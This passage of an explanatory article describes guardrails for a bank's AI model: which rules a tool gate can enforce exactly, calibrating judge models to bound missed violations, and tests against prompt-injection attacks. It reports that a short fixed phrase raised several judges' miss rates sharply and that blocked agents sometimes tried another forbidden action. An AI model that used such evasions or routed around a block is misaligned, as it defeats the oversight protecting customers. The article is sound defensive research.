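3. Call the policy a safety policy if every violation contains a bad prefix.
4. Block a call if adding it to the list would create a bad prefix, and allow it otherwise.

Ray proves that such a gate can block every violation and leave every sequence of permitted actions unaltered only if the policy is a safety policy and the gate can store enough information to recognise every bad prefix. The proof assumes that the facts the gate relies on, such as the amount and the recipient, are correct.

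A cap on transfers meets the conditions, but a rule that every payment is eventually confirmed does not.

| Actions so far | At most $100 per recipient and day | Every payment is eventually confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $60 | fine | not a bad prefix, since the confirmation may still come |
| Pay $60, pay $60 to the same recipient on the same day | bad prefix, since nothing later can bring the total below $120 | not a bad prefix |
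| Pay $60, then nothing for a year | fine | still not a bad prefix |

To enforce the cap, the gate needs only a running total for each recipient and day, and a trustworthy clock. It can't enforce the confirmation rule, however much history it stores. If it allows the first payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may have stopped one that the customer would have confirmed a minute later. The bank can avoid this problem by requiring confirmation before payment. A payment without an earlier confirmation is then a bad prefix.

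An enforceable rule can still contain a mistake, such as a condition that never applies. Ray shows that software can detect rules that can never fire if their counters only go up and the rules compare each counter with a fixed number, as daily caps do. No algorithm can do this for every rule set in a language with two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. A bank that wants to check its profile automatically therefore has a good reason to keep its rule language simple.

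### The best possible trade between misses and false blocks

Ray's assistant also has a rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients. A list of actions can't be used to determine whether a text contains personal data, so the gate has to rely on a judge that makes mistakes. The information the judge provides limits how far the gate can reduce the number of violations it misses without blocking more legitimate emails.

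Suppose the bank's judge rates each answer as low, medium or high risk for investment advice, with these invented frequencies:

| Rating | Share of forbidden answers | Share of permitted answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 2% | 35 |
| Medium | 25% | 18% | 1.4 |
| Low | 5% | 80% | 0.06 |

The best strategy is to block the ratings with the highest ratio first. Blocking only "high" gives a 30% miss rate and a 2% false-block rate. Blocking "medium" as well gives a 5% miss rate and a 20% false-block rate. To get a 10% miss rate, the bank could block all "high" answers and a random 80% of "medium" answers, which would give a false-block rate of 16.4%. No other rule based on these ratings has a lower false-block rate at that miss rate. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics that Ray applies to guardrails.

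More information, such as the customer's question or the source of an instruction, can improve the trade-off, but software that only reprocesses the same ratings can't. To test this, Ray built 123 pairs of tool calls that were identical except that the instruction came from the user in one version and from an untrusted tool result in the other. A judge that sees only the call can do no better than chance. With the context included, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorized version the higher score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 15 pairs and gave both versions the same score in the other 108, so additional information helps only if the judge can use it.

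### A calibrated bound on misses

Testing finished software estimates its miss rate, as in the earlier calculation with 300 tests. Calibration instead chooses a threshold that keeps the miss rate below a target. Suppose the bank has 99 examples of forbidden answers and wants to miss at most 5% of such answers.

1. The judge scores all 99 examples, with higher scores for more suspicious answers.
2. The bank sorts the scores and computes (99 + 1) × 0.05 = 5.
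3. The fifth-lowest score becomes the threshold, and the guardrail blocks every answer that scores at least that high.

If the next forbidden answer resembles the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The guardrail misses the answer only if its score is among the lowest five, so the probability of a miss is 5%. This bound holds for any judge, even a poor one, but a poor judge causes more false blocks, which the bound doesn't limit.

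With fewer than 19 examples, step 2 gives a number below one. No score can then be used as the threshold, so the procedure blocks everything, which meets the target but makes the assistant useless.

A conversation with several calls needs a stricter threshold for each call, because each one adds another chance of a miss. To keep the risk for the whole conversation at 5%, Ray's method divides that target by the number of calls. With 20 calls, the target is 0.25% per call, and the bank needs at least 399 forbidden examples to set any threshold. If the bank has recordings of whole conversations that resemble future ones, it can calibrate on those instead, without dividing the target.

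The bound mainly assumes that future violations are similar enough to the examples that shuffling the two together would make no difference. It can fail if the bank switches to a new model, if customers start asking about a new product, or if the examples are mislabelled. The bound also applies to the average miss rate over possible sets of examples, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold with a higher miss rate.

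Attackers deliberately break the assumption. Ray tested 11 judges on 35 forbidden requests, adding one short, fixed phrase to the text the judges saw without changing the requests. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight judges, and the change for the other three was inconclusive. A bank could allow for attacks by setting a lower target, but only if it knew the largest increase any attack could cause. A transfer cap avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the judge.

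### The bound in practice

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark, 97 of them legitimate and 35 written by an attacker. Depending on the judge, the chance that it scored a random attack higher than a random legitimate request was between 66% and 86%, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models weren't consistently better.

When the target was to miss at most 5% of attacks, calibration made all 23 judges block everything. This reflects the small amount of data more than the quality of the judges, because half of the 35 attacks were used for testing, leaving at most 18 for calibration. With a 10% target, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of legitimate requests. With a 20% target, it missed 13.8% of attacks, but the uncertainty range extended to 26.4%, so the test couldn't confirm that it met the target.

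The judges were given only the instructions, without the conversation or any tool results, which probably made the task harder than it would be at a bank. On a separate set of 60 labelled tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter judge with a 10% target missed 6.4% of violations and blocked only 3% of permitted calls. The set is too small to establish that results would be similar elsewhere, but it shows that a calibrated judge can meet its target while blocking few permitted calls if it separates them well from violations.

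Ray then tested a complete agent with a gate in front of its tools. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, and Ray tested each version on 949 simulated tasks that included an attack.

| | No gate | Gate with 7B judge | Gate with 3B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 45 (4.7%) | 30 (3.2%) | 4 (0.4%) |
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

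The smaller judge, with 3B parameters, stopped most attacks by blocking nearly everything. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, but the gate with this judge still blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The 7B judge's overall reduction in attacks could be due to chance.

Blocking also changed what the agent did next. In a second run with 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the 3B gate, but 5 succeeded only with it. With the 7B gate, 29 succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. A blocked agent may give up, or it may try something else that is also forbidden. Ray proves that recordings of an agent without a gate, even combined with the judge's scores, aren't always enough to tell which a blocked agent will do.

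The bank can't learn from record-only mode how the assistant would have responded to a block. Before relying on an error rate for tool calls, it should measure the rate again in a test environment with enforcement on.

### Sorting the bank's rules

The rules in version 12 fall into three groups.

| Rule | Group | What the bank can promise |
|---|---|---|
| `account_closure` | exact | No call to `close_account` runs |
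| `refund_cap` | exact | The ledger credits at most $100 per customer and day |
| `account_numbers` | exact | No text that matches the pattern appears in the final output |
| `if_a_check_cannot_run` | exact | No answer goes out without a readable verdict from every check |
| `investment_advice` | error rate | On a stated kind of traffic, at most a stated share of forbidden answers gets through |
| `fee_citation` | rewrite first | Nothing exact yet, because a classifier decides part of the rule |

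A profile's exact promises hold only if each check works as a reference monitor and receives correct facts. Proofs like LeanGuard's can rule out errors in the code that evaluates the rules.

The promises are also narrower than they look. `account_closure` covers only one of the tools that might close an account, and `account_numbers` doesn't catch a number written out in words. The bank can fix the first rule by enforcing it in the account system, just as it enforces the refund cap in the ledger. The second has no equally simple fix because there are too many ways to write a number.

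Code can check most of `fee_citation` exactly, but only for statements that a classifier has identified as being about fees. The bank could instead require a citation for every sentence except a fixed list of greetings and closing phrases. Code could then enforce exactly that each required citation is present, that the cited passage exists, and that it comes from a permitted source. Only the check that the passage supports the sentence would need an error rate.

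The bank's revised failure settings contain another rule that needs rewriting. When the ledger is down, refunds above the cap "queue for staff", which implies that someone will eventually review them. A gate can't enforce this because, however long a refund has waited, someone could still review it later. The bank could stop adding refunds to the queue while any request in it is more than one working day old. This doesn't force anyone to do the reviews, but it limits the backlog, and customers' complaints would soon reveal the problem.

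For rules about meaning, Amer and colleagues recommend stating the tolerated error rate, the expected use, the expected attacker and the people who review mistakes. The investment rule could then read:

```yaml
# INVENTED EXAMPLE
investment_advice:
  definition: written policy, with 400 labelled borderline answers
  misses: at most 5% of forbidden answers
  false_blocks: at most 1% of permitted answers
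  measured_on: random sample of customer chats, labelled again each month
  attackers: two testers for 40 hours, reported separately
  mistakes: the compliance team reviews complaints and can suspend the assistant
```

If no available judge meets both limits, the bank would have to accept more misses or more false blocks, give the judge more information, or narrow what the assistant may discuss. If the assistant gave a fixed reply to every question about investments, the judge would only have to recognise the subject, which is much easier than deciding whether an answer steers the customer.
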